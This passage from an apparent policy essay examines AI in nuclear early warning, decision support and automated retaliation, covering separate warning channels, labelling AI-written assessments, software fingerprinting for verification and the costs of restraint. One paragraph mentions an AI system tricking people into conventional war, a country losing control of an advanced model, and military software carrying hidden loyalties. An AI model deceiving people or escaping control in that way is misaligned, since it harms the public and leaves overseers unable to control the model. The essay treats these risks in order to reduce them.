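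For early warning, assessors should find out whether a new program shares software or training data with whatever is supposed to check it. A military does not need a treaty to do this or to add safeguards. It could require its satellite and radar teams to use separate models, or keep machine learning out of one of the two channels. It could also keep a direct feed from the sensors to a second command post. Such a feed helped American officers dismiss the alarm of June 1980.

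More time to decide would help regardless of what caused the alarm. One participant in the 2026 meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats and officers who talk to their counterparts move more slowly than machines. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that nuclear powers should move away from prompt retaliation. If a president could not launch on warning, a false alarm would pass when no warheads arrived.

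Ending launch on warning would probably reduce the danger of false alarms more than any rule about AI, because it would help whether the alarm came from a faulty chip, a forged signal or an AI model's error. It would also leave missiles in silos more exposed to a real attack. That matters more to a country that depends on silos and a single leader than to one with submarines at sea and several people ready to order retaliation.

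### Bad advice and automated retaliation

The 2022 promise nominally covers advice, but a human in the loop can still pass on a chatbot's mistake. In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the Arms Control Association argued that none of the main international efforts on military AI dealt adequately with decision support. The later UN resolution lists some of the dangers but sets no standard for decision-support software.

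The available remedies are mostly internal rules. A military could require a label on any assessment that AI helped to write, and forbid officers to raise the alert based on machine analysis that nobody has checked against the original evidence. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests reporting AI incidents to a shared system and preventing "function creep", in which software approved for a minor task is gradually used for a more sensitive one. The false report about the Chinese ship would clearly have belonged in such a system, but the public learned of it from journalists months later.

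Existing promises address automated retaliation better than any other danger. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls such retaliation highly risky and says governments should avoid it. The countries that made the promises have ruled out a machine that decides on its own to launch. Russia has made no such promise, but it could adopt the wording of the US-China statement and still keep its Perimeter system, because Perimeter passes the decision to an official in a bunker. A promise that excluded Perimeter would have to specify who may decide to launch and what that person must know.

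The promises are also vague about nuclear weapons that steer themselves. A human might decide to launch an uncrewed torpedo like Russia's Poseidon, which could then travel for days, but might be unable to recall it if the crisis ended before it arrived. NTI also considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky because the technology is still unreliable at identifying objects and navigating without satellite signals.

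### Dangers that the agreements mostly miss

No agreement limits the use of AI to find submarines and mobile launchers. Human control does not address the risk of a first strike that relies on this tracking, since people would order the strike. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550 and let inspectors count some of them, which made it easier to judge what a first strike could destroy. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear powers start by telling each other which AI capabilities they find most threatening.

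Such talks would be hard even between friendly governments, because a navy that named the sensor it feared most would tell its rival what to build. Countries could instead use a Cold War idea and agree to keep hostile ships and seabed sensors out of certain waters where missile submarines patrol. But if those waters were close to the Chinese coast, the United States would give up far more than China. For now, a government's best protection is to make its own weapons harder to find.

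Deception has a little more coverage. The 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to report interference with their warning systems, and the American law mentions checks on where orders come from. Neither covers a forged video or a planted intelligence report. The best safeguards are still calling back on a known number and having contacts who can confirm what the other side said. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a communications system that leaders could use if ordinary networks failed. Kelly and colleagues want American and Chinese officials to talk regularly before an AI crisis begins, which makes sense because officials are harder to impersonate to counterparts who already know them.

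No agreement specifically covers a takeover during a war. Rules on who may launch a nuclear weapon would not stop an AI system from tricking people into fighting with conventional weapons. The US-China dialogue could become relevant if it produced shared tests for advanced models, or a rule that each country warn the other when it loses control of one. The main safeguards against people using AI to seize power are domestic, such as using separate suppliers for military software and checking the software for hidden loyalties. Other governments can do little to enforce those safeguards.

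### Checking a promise about secret software

Countries may have no way to verify that humans control another country's nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for risk assessments points out. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but not the software that interprets a radar signal. No government will show a rival its command system's code, because that would reveal how to attack the system. An engineer could also remove a forbidden program before an inspection and reinstall it afterward.

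Even generous access would leave large gaps. If inspectors could examine 25 randomly chosen systems out of the roughly 250 in the American network, and only one of the 250 broke the rules, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If they drew a new random sample every year, the chance would reach about 65 percent after ten years, but only if nobody moved or hid the program in the meantime.

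Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of a program, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code. A government could give its rival the fingerprint of an approved program and later show that a particular machine still runs that program, without disclosing how it works. This would not prove that the program was safe or that no other machine could send a launch order. Hardware is easier to examine, because if only a hand-operated switch can close a launch circuit, inspectors can look at wires instead of code. They would still have to worry about a hidden way around the switch.

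The Arms Control Association proposes regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, along with independent audits. A country's own auditors could see much more than foreigners could, and they sometimes publish what they find, as Congress's auditors did after NORAD's false alarms. A rival might not believe the findings, but the country's legislators could still use them to demand repairs.

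Verification matters much less for some measures than for others. A country that keeps its two warning channels separate is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rivals do, and its rivals are safer too. Labeling AI-written intelligence has the same benefits. A promise not to use AI to hunt submarines is different, because a country that kept it while its rival cheated could lose its deterrent. Governments waiting for a verifiable treaty could therefore adopt most of the protections against false alarms and bad advice now.

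### What restraint could cost

The main objection to limits on AI is that they could keep useful tools out of nuclear systems. A ban could even cause a war if it excluded software that would have exposed a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities to improve planning, maintenance, and the safety and security of the weapons, but gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a diplomat from Mexico, which proposed the UN resolution, accepts that AI could help identify threats more accurately.

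This is a good argument against banning AI from early warning, but a military could use AI there without giving it the power to raise an alarm alone. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, a pair of alarms in quiet times meant about a 50 percent chance of a real attack. Suppose a separate AI system checked each pair and confirmed 99 percent of real attacks and 10 percent of false alarms. A pair it confirmed would mean about a 91 percent chance of a real attack.

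Adding the AI check would also increase missed attacks, from about 20 in 1,000 with the two sensors alone to about 30. Su and colleagues say fear of missing an attack is one of the pressures that could lead governments to adopt more AI, and a country that relied on launching before impact might refuse to accept the ten extra misses. A country whose submarines would survive could still retaliate after a missed attack, so it could accept a warning system that required much stronger evidence before reporting one.

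The figures also assume that the AI system's mistakes are independent of the sensors' mistakes, which is unlikely if the system learned from the same recordings as the sensors' software. Officers would still need to see the alarms the system had rejected.

Limits on AI as an adviser would sacrifice less benefit, because analysts can still read the original reports and usually have time to do so in a crisis that lasts for days. The loss would be greatest for an overworked staff with thousands of intercepts to read, because a model might find the one message that mattered. A rule that let the model find the message but required a person to read it before anyone acted would keep most of that benefit.
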